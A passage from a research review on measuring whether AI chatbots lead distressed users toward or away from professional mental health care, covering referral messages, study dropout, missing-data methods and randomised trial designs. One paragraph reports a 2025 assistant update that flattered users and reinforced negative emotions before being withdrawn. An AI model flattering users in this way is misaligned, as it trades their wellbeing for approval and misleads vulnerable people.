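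This kind of message can correct a false belief about the police, but it is unlikely to persuade someone whose last call went badly. At the start, 49 of the 74 participants said they might avoid crisis lines in future because the lines wouldn't help. The 25 who had called one before rated its helpfulness at 1.12 out of 5 on average. Coppersmith and colleagues suggest offering a wider range of help, such as coping skills. For some users, a different service or a friend might also be a better referral than the same hotline.

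### Telling users what a chatbot can't do

An assistant can also encourage people to seek help by stating its limits clearly. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, published in September 2026, tested this with 768 college students in China. Each student read a description of an imaginary university chatbot. A random half of the descriptions included a warning that the chatbot could not replace diagnosis, therapy or crisis care, and a separately chosen random half included an assurance about privacy.

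| Description included | Intention to seek professional help (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Neither message | 3.34 |
| Privacy assurance | 3.39 |
| Boundary warning | 3.77 |
| Both | 3.96 |

The warning raised intentions to seek help by about half a point, and students who read it also expected to rely less on the chatbot when they needed a professional. This is at least some evidence that such warnings don't put people off seeking help.

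The students' stated willingness is weak evidence that they would contact a professional. They had not talked to the chatbot, and the researchers did not select them for being distressed. The questions also nearly repeated the warning. It said that users should contact professionals when distress is severe, and the students then rated their willingness to do so if distress became severe. A student could score higher just by reading the text carefully.

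The Dutch trial measured intention and behaviour in the same people. After the tailored message, participants rated their likelihood of contacting the helpline at 2.78 out of 5, compared with 2.55 after the general advice. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, yet they clicked no more often, so the message would have looked like a success if the trial had measured only intentions. Some participants may have called later, but Van der Burgt and colleagues could not check this because the helpline is anonymous.

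Intentions can still help predict who will seek help, as they did in the German study of untreated depression. On Koko, 69.0% of people who said they were very likely to use a crisis service later reported doing so, compared with 43.3% of the rest.

### What AI companies have published

AI companies are in the best position to track what people do after a referral, at least up to whether they click the link. Neither these companies nor the helplines appear to have published figures on how many people click, call or see someone after a chatbot recommends human help.

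OpenAI has come closest with Trusted Contact, a feature it launched in May 2026. Users can name someone for ChatGPT to alert if it detects a serious safety risk. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a spokesperson describes "good adoption" but gives no numbers. To judge the feature, we would need to know how many users adopt it, how often ChatGPT sends an alert, how often the contact gets in touch and whether the user then gets help.

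With the alert, someone in crisis doesn't have to open a link or call anyone, but they must have found the feature and chosen a contact beforehand. NPR had a colleague open a new account, and the app didn't mention the feature during set-up. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT at first said she might be thinking of another app. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist quoted in the article, says that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, which could make them reluctant to name anyone.

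If companies publish click counts, readers should treat them cautiously. ResourceBot's participants could open a list of crisis services at any time, and they selected a service from it 199 times. In the evening surveys, they reported using any kind of help three times. They skipped about a third of those surveys, so the true number may be higher, but clicks would still have been a very poor estimate of how often they contacted a service.

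### Which kind of referral works best?

An assistant can refer someone to human help in at least four ways, but researchers have tested only one of them in randomised trials that measured something close to behaviour.

| Design | Evidence on behaviour |
|---|---|
| A fixed message with a hotline number | Control groups in both trials saw standard referral information, but no group went without it, so its own effect is unknown |
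| A reply to the person's stated barrier | Two randomised trials: more self-reported use on Koko, no more clicks in the Netherlands |
| Help with booking | None of these trials randomised it; the veterans' results are encouraging but have no comparison group |
| A later check-in | None of these trials compared people who received one with people who did not |

Help with booking seems the most promising, because it reduces the number of steps to getting help instead of trying to persuade people to take them. Suppose the assistant in the invented example offers to arrange an appointment for the 540 people who read its message, and 10% accept. Even if only half of those 54 turn up, because agreeing was so easy, the clinic sees 27 people instead of 18. Chatbots already take self-referrals for some NHS services. But an assistant may need the user's name, insurance details and consent to share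 them before it can book an appointment.

A check-in a few days later could be used to ask what stopped the person from getting help and to suggest something else. *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*, by Gould, Lake and colleagues, evaluated crisis counsellors' follow-up with 550 callers, but it concerned callers' perceptions of the care they received. Koko's later message was a kind of check-in, because asking people whether they had tried a service also reminded those who hadn't. Both groups received it, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Anyone testing a check-in will face the same problem if they measure the outcome by asking, because the question would remind the comparison group too. They could use appointment records instead, or give the check-in enough time to work before asking both groups the same questions.

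Better support during the conversation may not be enough to get people to use a referral. *The impact of structured care versus usual care on service uptake* reports a trial among distressed callers to a cancer support line. Of those offered a referral, 39% of patients and 28% of carers used it, and structured care made no clear difference in either group.

Young adults asked to design their own assistant suggested help that goes beyond a referral. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) gave 17 of them several scenarios, including one in which an assistant helps someone find a professional, prepare for the appointment and keep going between sessions. In another scenario, about confiding in someone close, participants wanted help deciding what to say and something to show the other person. An assistant could do the same before a first appointment by condensing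 a long conversation into half a page for the GP. Nobody in the study tried this with a real appointment, but a test would be easy to run and should measure whether patients attended and what they told the doctor.

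## How do study dropout and stopped use distort results?

Most participants in the Koko trial didn't answer a follow-up question that came just hours later. A study of later help-seeking has to keep people answering for months. Starting therapy or falling into a crisis could lead someone to stop filling in questionnaires, and these are two of the most important events to detect.

### Three meanings of "dropout"

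Jabir, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, count participants as dropouts if they don't complete the questionnaire at the end of a trial. *Retention and Engagement in Culturally Adapted Digital Mental Health Interventions*, a review of 23 studies, uses "dropout" to mean not finishing the programme. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes*, an observational study of group therapy, uses it to mean leaving therapy itself, which was 23 percentage points less common among patients who had the AI tool.

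A participant can drop out of the study, stop using the AI or disengage from care, and can do any one of these without the others. Study dropout leaves researchers without that person's outcome data. Disengagement from care is itself an outcome, but questionnaires can detect it only in people who still answer them.

When people stop using an assistant, researchers can still measure their outcomes, but the average effect shrinks. Suppose an assistant lowers the share of regular users who see a clinician by 10 percentage points, but only 40% of the people who get it become regular users. If it has no effect on the rest, the intention-to-treat effect (the difference between the groups as randomised) is 4 points, and a trial needs about six times as many participants to detect it as it would to detect 10 points. The 4-point figure is the right answer for a health service that wants to know what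 happens when it offers people an assistant, because people will be free to ignore the offer, although *Attrition Revisited* describes such a figure as an underestimate of what a programme could achieve.

### The law of attrition

Eysenbach (2005) observed in *The Law of Attrition* that in any trial of an online health programme, a substantial proportion of participants stop using the programme or drop out of the study. In a randomised trial of Moodgym, a website for depression with five modules, 41 of 182 participants (22.5%) completed all five, compared with 97 of the 19,607 people (0.5%) who used the site without joining a trial. Eysenbach attributed much of the difference to research assistants, who kept contacting the trial participants.

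Eysenbach proposed plotting the share of people still using a programme over time. If a constant proportion of the remaining users leaves each week, the share remaining after t weeks is e^(−kt), where k is the rate of leaving. Half the users have then gone after (ln 2)/k weeks, which Eysenbach calls the usage half-life. In other programmes, most people may stay for a while out of curiosity, then many leave quickly and a stable core remains. The half-life would summarise these programmes poorly because it leaves out the core users, who have the most exposure to the programme.

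Eysenbach also suggested that study dropout tends to follow stopped use, because people who have lost interest in a programme have little reason to answer questions about it. The Moodgym trial fits this idea. After six weeks, the researchers followed up 89.3% of the control group, 84.9% of a group using another website and 74.7% of the Moodgym group.

### How many people do trials lose?

Jabir, Lin and colleagues pooled 41 randomised trials of mental health chatbots published by June 2022. About 22% of people in the chatbot groups did not complete the final questionnaire (95% confidence interval 17% to 27%). Dropout was 18% in trials of up to eight weeks and 27% in longer ones, and ranged from 0% to 71% across individual trials. The figure for short trials may be too low because small trials that lost many people seem to be missing from the published research.

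The odds of dropping out were 28% higher in the chatbot groups than in the control groups. If 20% of a control group dropped out, about 24% of the chatbot group would. In short trials, the gap was larger when the control group was on a waiting list, perhaps because people waiting for the chatbot have a reason to stay.

In the longer trials, about 33% of people dropped out when the chatbot worked alone and 20% when it came with human support. Fewer people also dropped out when the chatbot had a symptom tracker (16%, compared with 33% without one). These are comparisons between different trials, and neither difference was clear when Jabir and colleagues analysed short and long trials together. No participant characteristic reliably predicted dropout, though only 16 of the trials examined this.

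Trials of mental health apps lose participants at a similar rate to trials of face-to-face therapy and drugs. Lifeboat Foundation's *Uptake, Adherence, and Attrition in Clinical Trials of Depression and Anxiety Apps* summarises a meta-analysis of 79 trials, in which 18% of participants were missing at the end of the programme and 28% at a later follow-up. The researchers, quoted in HCPLive (2025), put the loss at about 17% in trials of face-to-face therapy and 15% to 30% in drug trials.

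There seems to be no pooled dropout rate for generative AI chatbots yet. Most of the chatbots in the 2024 meta-analysis followed fixed rules. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 trials of generative chatbots to estimate their effect on symptoms, not their dropout rate.

People stop using apps much faster outside trials. *From Prediction to Interaction* reports that median retention for popular mental health apps was 3.9% after 15 days and 3.3% after 30. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 82% of participants who complete a typical app trial, because retention measures whether people still use the app, while completion measures whether they answer a questionnaire. *Rates of Attrition and Dropout in App-Based Interventions for Chronic Disease* notes that trials tend to count everyone as a user unless they have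 stopped entirely, which hides how many barely used the app.

The retention figures probably don't apply to general-purpose assistants either. Someone who no longer confides in ChatGPT may still ask it for recipes every day. Researchers therefore have to define stopped use as the end of support conversations, not the end of all use.

### Who was left in recent trials?

Recent studies of generative AI have kept between a seventh and nine-tenths of their participants. Two smaller studies offer a useful comparison with the month-long trials. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta (2026) compared a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and no chatbot over three weeks. In *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot*, Pinna, Galletta and colleagues (2026) gave students at a Swiss university a chatbot for two to four weeks.

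| Study | Started | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 28 days of ChatGPT | 2,539 enrolled | 1,394 completed the protocol (55%); 981 in the analysis (39%) |
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks of conversations | 2,028 | 1,820 (90%) |
| Kirk and colleagues, one session | 1,506 | 87% returned about a month later |
| Kuta | 147 | 92 answered the final survey (63%) |
| Pinna and colleagues | 42 | 6 answered the final survey (14%) |

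In the ChatGPT trial, Shi and colleagues excluded 757 people for missing too many daily tasks or using ChatGPT too little, and another 637 for missing surveys. They had planned these exclusions, but the remaining data can't show what happens to people who stop the conversations. If someone stopped in the second week because a friend had become easier to talk to, the analysis would miss that move towards human help. If this happened more often in the group with personal topics, the results exaggerate the shift towards AI.

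Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour, added bonuses for completed weeks and allowed one missed session a week. Dropout did not differ between the versions of the AI, so it is unlikely to explain their results. However, the payments also gave people a reason to keep talking to an AI they might otherwise have stopped using. Researchers studying later help-seeking would do better to pay participants for their answers and leave them free to stop using the assistant.

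In the three-week trial, 39% of the therapy chatbot group and 62% of the ChatGPT group completed all nine sessions. But 64% of the therapy chatbot group and 60% of the ChatGPT group answered the final survey, close to the control group's 65%. So people who stop using a chatbot don't always drop out of the study, at least over a few weeks. The gap in completed sessions may be partly due to how they were recorded, because the therapy app logged its own sessions while ChatGPT users confirmed theirs.

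People who answered Kuta's final survey tended to be younger than the full group that started, and to have had a more positive attitude to AI from the beginning. If such people are also more willing to use AI in place of a clinician, a survey of those who remain will overstate how common this is.

The Swiss study shows how protecting privacy can make follow-up harder. Pinna and colleagues collected no email addresses and had no way to contact participants, so they could not ask for missing answers. Nineteen students did give feedback in person during sessions with the university's counsellors, which suggests that many who ignored the survey were still willing to talk about the chatbot.

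### Why it matters who stops answering

Missing answers do little harm beyond shrinking the sample if they are missing completely at random, as when a server fault deletes a tenth of the questionnaires. The confusing term "missing at random" describes a weaker condition, in which the chance of an answer going missing depends only on things the researchers have recorded, such as age or distress at the start. Researchers can correct for that, but they can't fully correct for answers that are "missing not at random", where the chance depends on the missing answer itself, even among people with the same recorded data.

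People who leave are often those in greater need. In *Effectiveness and Lessons Learned From an Occupational E-Mental Health Intervention*, a workplace trial, participants who dropped out had started with more depression, anxiety and stress than those who stayed. *Effects, Acceptability, and Use*, a trial of an app for young drinkers, lost 63% of its participants in the first week and 96% by week 33, and heavier drinkers were more likely to leave. Both trials recorded these differences at the start, so the researchers could adjust for them, but not for changes that happened after a participant's last answer.

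Dropout can reverse a study's result. Suppose an assistant leads people into therapy, so that 300 of 1,000 users see a clinician, compared with 200 of 1,000 people in the control group. The final survey has an 80% response rate, except among users who have seen a clinician, who lose interest in a study about AI and respond only 40% of the time. Among those who answer, about 18% of the AI group and 20% of the control group have seen a clinician. The assistant therefore appears to reduce the share of people who see a clinician by about 2 percentage points, when it actually raised it by 10.

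The effect of a crisis is harder to predict. The study may undercount contact with professionals if people in hospital don't respond, and may undercount unmet need if it loses people who are too depressed to open an email and may have seen nobody.

Kuta tested whether answers were missing completely at random and got a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for rejecting this. That is weak reassurance in a trial of 147 people. No test of the collected data can rule out that whether an answer is missing depends on what it would have been.

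### The worst case

Researchers often assume that everyone who stops answering had a bad or unchanged outcome. Eysenbach recommends this to avoid bias, but it can create bias in a study of help-seeking. Suppose 25% of each group see a clinician, and the follow-up rates match those of the Moodgym trial. If researchers count the missing people as having seen nobody, the rates become 18.7% in the programme group and 22.3% in the control group, so the programme appears to make people less likely to see a clinician.

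A more honest analysis starts by working out every result that the missing answers allow. Suppose a trial has 1,000 people in each group and 30% of each group don't answer. Among those who do, 20% of the AI group and 25% of the control group have seen a clinician.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 700 | 700 |
| Of these, saw a clinician | 140 | 175 |
| Total if no missing person saw one | 140 (14.0%) | 175 (17.5%) |
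| Total if every missing person saw one | 440 (44.0%) | 475 (47.5%) |

The lowest possible effect is −33.5 percentage points (14.0 − 47.5), and the highest is +26.5 (44.0 − 17.5). The range is 60 points wide because 30% of each group is missing, and recruiting more people would not narrow it. With the same observed rates, the range would exclude zero only if less than 5% of each group were missing, which few chatbot trials achieve.

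The calculation shows that a confident answer from this trial would depend on assumptions about the people who did not reply, even though it is very unlikely that all the missing people in one group saw a clinician and none in the other did.

### What weighting and imputation assume

Weighting lets the people who answer represent similar people who don't. Suppose a group of 1,000 includes 400 severely distressed people, 40% of whom see a clinician, and 600 others, 10% of whom see one. Half of the severely distressed people answer, compared with 80% of the others. The true rate of contact is 22%, but the rate among those who answer is 19%. If each severely distressed person who answers counts as 2 people and each other person who answers counts as 1.25, the estimate returns to 22%.

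Weighting by distress works only if, within each level of distress, the people who answer are like those who don't. If 30% of the severely distressed people who had started therapy answered, compared with 63% of the other severely distressed people, the weighted estimate would be about 16%.

Multiple imputation fills in each missing answer several times with plausible values, based on people with similar records. Researchers analyse each completed data set and combine the results, using the variation between results to estimate how much uncertainty the missing answers add. The method makes good use of partial records, such as those of someone who answered at one and three months but not at six. It usually also assumes that answers are missing at random. Both methods need recorded information that predicts who will answer or what they would have said. The 2024 meta-analysis found no reliable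 predictors, which is a reason not to expect too much of either method.

*Digital therapeutics for mental health* describes an older method that carries each person's last answer forward. For time to first contact, this means assuming that anyone who leaves the study before seeing a clinician never sees one.

Researchers can also narrow the worst-case range by limiting how much missing people are assumed to differ from those who answered. In the example with 30% missing, suppose the rate of contact among missing people is between half and twice the rate among those who answered in the same group. The effect then lies between −15.5 and +4.8 points. Readers who find this assumption too generous can substitute their own. Researchers can also calculate how large a difference would erase the result. If missing people in the control group resembled those who answered, the 5-point difference would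 vanish if 37% of the missing people in the AI group had seen a clinician, compared with 20% of those who answered. That is plausible if starting therapy makes people stop replying.

Lee bounds are another method, useful when one group loses more people than the other. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people answer in the control group and 700 of 1,000 in the AI group, again with contact rates of 25% and 20%. If being in the AI group can only make people less likely to answer, 100 of the people who answered in the control group would not have answered in the AI group. Removing 100 control group members who did not see a clinician gives the lower bound on the effect, −8.6 percentage points, and removing 100 who did gives the upper bound, +5.7. These bounds apply only to people who would answer in either group, so they leave out anyone whom the assistant led to start therapy and leave the study.

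### Getting the missing answers

Preventing missing answers is better than modeling them. The full set of questionnaires suggested for a one-year trial requires about 40 answers at each follow-up. Researchers could text people who ignore it a single question, asking whether they have seen a professional about their mental health since the study began and, if so, in which month.

Reminders may reduce dropout and stopped use, but the evidence is mixed. The meta-analysis of app trials found lower dropout in trials that used reminders, while Jabir and colleagues found no clear difference for chatbots. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* (Tong, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a coding error prevented the planned randomisation of reminders. People recruited later all got daily reminders and completed more of the chatbot sessions than the first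 batch, who got none, but the batches may have differed in other ways.

If money is short, researchers should spend it on a random sample of the people who didn't answer instead of trying everyone once more. In the trial with 300 missing from each group, they could pick 60 from each at random, phone them repeatedly and pay them well for five minutes. Suppose 48 of each 60 answer, and 24 of the 48 in the AI group and 12 of the 48 in the control group have seen a clinician. If these people represent the rest of the missing, 29% of the whole AI group and 25% of the whole control group have seen one, which is a 4-point increase instead of the apparent 5-point reduction.

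The small sample makes that estimate imprecise, with a margin of error of about ±6 points. But the worst-case range shrinks from 60 points to 12 (−3.5 to +8.5, before sampling error), because only a fifth of the people in the random sample are still missing. Random selection is essential because the 48 easiest people to reach would probably resemble those who had already answered.

Another remedy is to take outcomes from clinic or insurance records, which cover people who have stopped answering questionnaires, as long as they agreed to this at the start. Jabir and colleagues found in their earlier review of outcome measures that 84% of the measures in chatbot studies were self-report questionnaires, so most studies have had no other outcome data for people who stopped answering.

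### What stopped use can mean

When a user stops coming back for support conversations, it may be the best possible outcome, although companies generally treat it as a loss. *Operationalizing Engagement With an Interpretation Bias Smartphone App Intervention* lists reasons people stop using mental health apps, including having got what they needed, boredom, fatigue and technical problems. Everett Rogers, who studied how new ideas spread, distinguished between giving something up out of disappointment and giving it up for something better, and Eysenbach borrows this distinction. In health care the two often go together, because a disappointed person still needs help from somewhere.

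| Why support conversations stopped | Distress afterwards | Contact with a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| The user recovered | Low | Not needed |
| The assistant was disappointing | Still high | Possible, but the user may have given up on help |
| The user found human care | May still be high | Yes, often before or around the last conversation |
| The user switched to another AI | Any level | Any |

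All four look the same in the first assistant's chat logs. Researchers can tell most of them apart with a depression score, the date of any first appointment and a question about other AI tools. The order of events also matters, because a user who saw a therapist in March and stopped confiding in the assistant in April may have replaced it with therapy, while one who stopped in March and saw a therapist in July may have gone four months without help.

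Comparing people who keep using an assistant with those who stop can easily mislead. Suppose 1,000 people start confiding in an AI that has no effect on whether they see a therapist. Over six months, 200 of them see one, and 150 of those then stop using the AI. Of the other 800, 400 stop for other reasons. Among the 450 remaining users, 11% have seen a therapist, compared with 27% of the 550 who stopped. Seeing a therapist led people to stop using the AI, but the comparison makes it look as if continued use keeps people out of therapy.

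Eysenbach proposes waiting until only regular users are left and then randomly withdrawing the programme from half of them. This gives a fair comparison among regular users, but Eysenbach warns that it works only if the programme's effects disappear when people stop using it. Support conversations may not meet that condition, since someone who has learned to confide in an AI could switch to a different one. Withdrawing support from people who have come to rely on it could also harm them.

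A simpler step is for researchers to ask participants who have gone a month without a support conversation why they stopped. This could be a single question, with options for feeling better, finding the AI unhelpful, getting help from a person and using a different AI. People don't always know why they stopped, so researchers should check the answers against participants' symptoms and appointments.

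## How can an assistant already in use be tested by randomisation?

A group assigned to go without AI is unlikely to do so for long, because people can easily switch to another assistant.

In the three-week trial of a therapy chatbot, Kuta told the control group not to use any chatbot for psychological help. Such an instruction is hard to enforce for three weeks, let alone six months. If 90% of an AI group and 40% of a no-AI group confide in a chatbot, the groups differ in use by 50 percentage points instead of 100. The trial then shows only half the effect of use and needs about four times as many people to detect it.

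Many users will also refuse to take part. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to compare software developers' work with and without AI. More developers than before declined to join because they did not want to work without AI, though lower pay probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were keeping some tasks out of the study for the same reason. A trial of support conversations could similarly lose the people who rely on AI most, and AI may affect their later care the most.

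Researchers can work around these problems in several ways, but each design answers a different question.

| Design | What researchers randomise | Effect it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid abstention | Payment to stop using AI | Doing without AI for some weeks, among people willing to stop | Few people volunteer, and long abstention is expensive |
| Holdout | Which users keep the assistant's old behaviour | Changing that behaviour | It can't show what would happen without AI |
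| Staggered rollout | When a region or account gets a feature | Getting the feature earlier | The comparison ends once everyone has it |
| Encouragement | An invitation to use the assistant | The invitation and, with more assumptions, use among the people it persuades | The invitation may change help-seeking directly |
| Micro-randomised trial | Whether a prompt appears at each eligible moment | The prompt over the next hours or days | It can't isolate effects months later |

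### Paying people to stop

The model for abstention trials comes from social media research. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because the control group was also asked to stay off for a time, its members had less reason to drop out or to guess what the researchers hoped to find.

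Staying off Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041. But fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study. Phone tracking showed that participants spent about three-quarters of the time freed from Facebook, and all the time freed from Instagram, on other apps. Participants in a trial that blocked only one chatbot could likewise switch to other apps.

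In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this design to AI assistants between May and July 2026. Their 625 US participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services in Chrome and checked each participant's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. It could not detect the use of other assistants on phones, so the researchers relied on participants to report this. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group had complied.

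Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The 14-day group also met more people in person and reported more social support. Their emotional state did not detectably change. Two weeks after the abstention period, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

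Participants in the 14-day group were asked how their social lives had changed. In 7.7% of responses, they mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. This is direct, if self-reported, evidence of substitution. However, the examples include asking relatives for recipes and brainstorming with colleagues, which are very different from telling someone about depression.

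The loneliness result needs to be replicated. The margin of error runs from about 0.01 to 0.19, and the researchers had recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3. Only 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the 14-day group, who could earn an $80 bonus instead of $5.71. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, abstention would look more helpful than it was. Weighting the data for dropout gave similar results, but weighting can't rule out this bias.

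The trial also measured the effect of giving up AI altogether. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversation topics, and the trial did not measure contact with clinicians. Paying people the same $40 a week to abstain for six months would cost $1,040 per person, or about $14 million for a group of 13,500. People who depend on AI for support would probably want more.

### Holding back a change

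A company can run a randomised test without a no-AI group by comparing two versions of its assistant. In a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users keeps the old version while everyone else gets the new one. For example, the new version might be trained to ask distressed users whether anyone close to them knows, and to offer help with booking an appointment. If 5% of users keep the old version for a year, the difference in average clinic visits between them and everyone else is the effect of the change.

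AI companies already run short experiments of this kind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes testing model updates on a small number of users and looking at their ratings, preferences and usage. An April 2025 update did well on those measures but turned out to flatter users and reinforce negative emotions, and the company began withdrawing it within days. The test measured whether users liked the update, which is a poor guide to how it affects them.

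Few experiments last long enough to measure later care. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Platform experiments typically last between three days and three months, though at least seven platforms have run some for longer. The experts thought short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. For instance, in 95% of 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months.

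Changes to the quality of content are one exception. Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from the feed ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. An assistant that became more agreeable might similarly please users at first and disappoint them later. Sigerson and colleagues also note that short-run results can be a poor guide when the outcome is an infrequent event, such as a travel booking. Clinic visits are also infrequent, so a two-week test would provide little information about them.

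A long holdout still needs a clear purpose. *SQR* (2018), an industry paper on online experiments, warns that companies often run long holdouts and then end them without learning anything. Holdouts are better suited to changes of uncertain benefit than to established crisis safeguards. In its holdouts, for example, Meta delays enforcement of its content rules by at most seven days, and never delays it for severe violations.

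Most users will never encounter a change that affects only support conversations. Suppose 2% of users have such a conversation, and the change lowers their rate of professional contact from 10% to 9%. If everyone's rate starts at 10%, the average across all users falls by 0.02 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 35 million people in each group. The company can instead run the same distress detector in both groups and follow only the users it identifies. In each group, it would then need about 13,500 such users, drawn from 675,000 accounts. The detector must identify them before the two versions respond differently, or the groups will no longer be comparable.

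### Randomising the date

A company that wants everyone to have a feature eventually can still randomise when each account gets it. If one group of accounts gets it in January and another in July, the second group serves as the comparison for six months. After that, no comparison group is left, so a fast rollout can't show effects on care that take months to appear.

Randomising whole regions makes sense when health services publish only regional totals, or when users in the same place are likely to influence one another. But people in one region share clinics and waiting lists, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated people. The required sample grows by a factor of

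1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of users per region and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 10,000 users per region and a correlation of only 0.001, the factor is 11. A trial that needed 13,500 people per group would then need about 148,000, or 15 regions per group.

Allcott and colleagues cite research that used Facebook's staggered rollout across US colleges in 2004 and 2005 to show that the site worsened students' mental health. Nobody randomised the rollout dates, so that result depends on assumptions about how students' mental health at the different colleges would have compared without Facebook.

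*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned workers licences for Copilot, an AI assistant, and followed them for six months. An employer can withhold a licence, which isn't possible with a free chatbot. Many workers who got a licence did not use it regularly, so the researchers also estimated the effect on those who became regular users because they got one.

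### Inviting people to use it

An encouragement design randomises who is prompted to use an assistant, rather than who uses it. Everyone remains free to use AI or ignore it, so the trial doesn't need to keep anyone away from chatbots. For example, a health insurer could send a random half of its members a prompt to try an AI assistant for stress.

| | No prompt | Prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
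| Use AI for support | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| See a professional within six months | 10.0% | 9.4% | −0.6 points |

The intention-to-treat effect is −0.6 percentage points. To find the effect of AI use itself, we divide by the change in use:

−0.6 / 0.20 = −3 percentage points

For every 1,000 members prompted, 200 start using AI because of the prompt and six fewer see a professional. If the prompt affected only those 200, their rate of seeing a professional fell by six in 200, or 3 percentage points. Hesser (2020), in *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence*, calls this the complier average causal effect. Angrist, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Instrumental Variables in Randomized Trials* that comparing people who used a treatment with those who didn't would bring back selection bias.

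The estimate of −3 points depends on several assumptions. The prompt must be assigned at random, increase AI use, and not deter anyone who would otherwise have used AI. One member's prompt must not affect another member's care. Above all, the prompt must affect professional contact only through AI use.

That last assumption could easily fail. A message about stress might itself prompt some members to see a GP. Suppose it sends four extra people in every 1,000 straight to a professional. AI use must then have kept ten away to produce the overall fall of six, and the true effect on the people persuaded to use AI is −5 percentage points instead of −3. The difference is this large because dividing by 0.20 multiplies any direct effect of the message by five.

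The insurer could reduce this risk by sending the control group a message that also mentions stress but not AI. It could instead make the assistant easier to open, without mentioning health. Researchers can also examine members who already confided in an AI every day. The message can hardly increase their use, so a change in their visits would suggest that the message itself had an effect.

The estimate also applies only to the 20% who used AI because of the prompt. It does not measure the effect on the 30% who would have used AI anyway, who probably include the heaviest users, or on the 50% who ignored the prompt.

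Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, ran a similar trial at a public hospital in China, but for outpatient care in general. They randomly chose two-thirds of physicians, whose patients then had a 50% chance of receiving a link to a medical chatbot when they booked online. Patients used the chatbot before 17.1% of the visits for which the hospital offered it. Hospital records showed that the offer reduced return visits within two weeks by 1.2 percentage points, which implies a reduction of 7.0 points among those who used the chatbot because of the offer. The result was only marginally significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis allowed for similarities between patients of the same physician.

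Patients offered the chatbot also reported lower satisfaction and less intention to follow their physician's advice. This is rare randomised evidence that AI advice might weaken the relationship with a clinician, but only 13% of patients answered the survey, and the response rate was lower in the chatbot group. All the patients had already booked an appointment, so the trial couldn't show whether AI delays the first one.

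Chen and colleagues limited contamination, meaning AI use in the control group, by choosing a hospital whose patients were mostly rural and had little experience of AI. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the results may not apply to people who have confided in an assistant for years.

### Randomising each prompt

A micro-randomised trial repeatedly randomises each person to receive a prompt or no prompt. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing experimental designs, gives the example of an app for people trying not to smoke. After each short survey about the urge to smoke, the app randomises whether to send a prompt, unless the person is driving. Researchers then compare lapses over the next three hours with and without a prompt.

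For an AI assistant, an eligible moment might be a message that expresses distress but no immediate danger. The assistant would randomly either offer to help the user contact someone or continue the conversation as usual. Three days later, researchers would ask whether the user had contacted anyone. Each user would contribute several comparisons, so researchers could learn fairly quickly when the offer works best, for example late at night or after a quarrel.

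Mental health researchers already use this design. *Personalizing digital mental health* describes a trial in which researchers randomised text messages based on therapy skills every day for 60 days and asked participants about their mood three hours after each one. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* sets out plans for a 12-week trial of people with chronic pain, run inside the chatbot Wysa.

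Users of an assistant usually start conversations themselves, which complicates the design of a randomised trial. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), psychotherapy students started their own practice sessions and the system randomly chose a review activity after each one, so students who practised more were randomised more often. In a trial of support conversations, frequent users would likewise count for more in the average, and an early prompt could change how often someone returned.

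Researchers can also combine this method with encouragement. *Causal effects of sedentary breaks on affective and cognitive parameters* randomly prompted people to take breaks from sitting, in order to estimate the effect of the breaks themselves. Random prompts to talk to an assistant could similarly help estimate how a support conversation affects mood or contact with friends over the next few hours.

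The design is much less useful for measuring effects on clinic visits six months later. A user with eight eligible moments and a 50% chance of a prompt at each has a 99.6% chance of getting at least one, so almost no users go without prompts and can serve as a comparison group. To address this, a company could randomly assign a tenth of users to never get prompts and compare their later care with everyone else's.

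### How many people does a trial need?

For two equal groups, the approximate number of people needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

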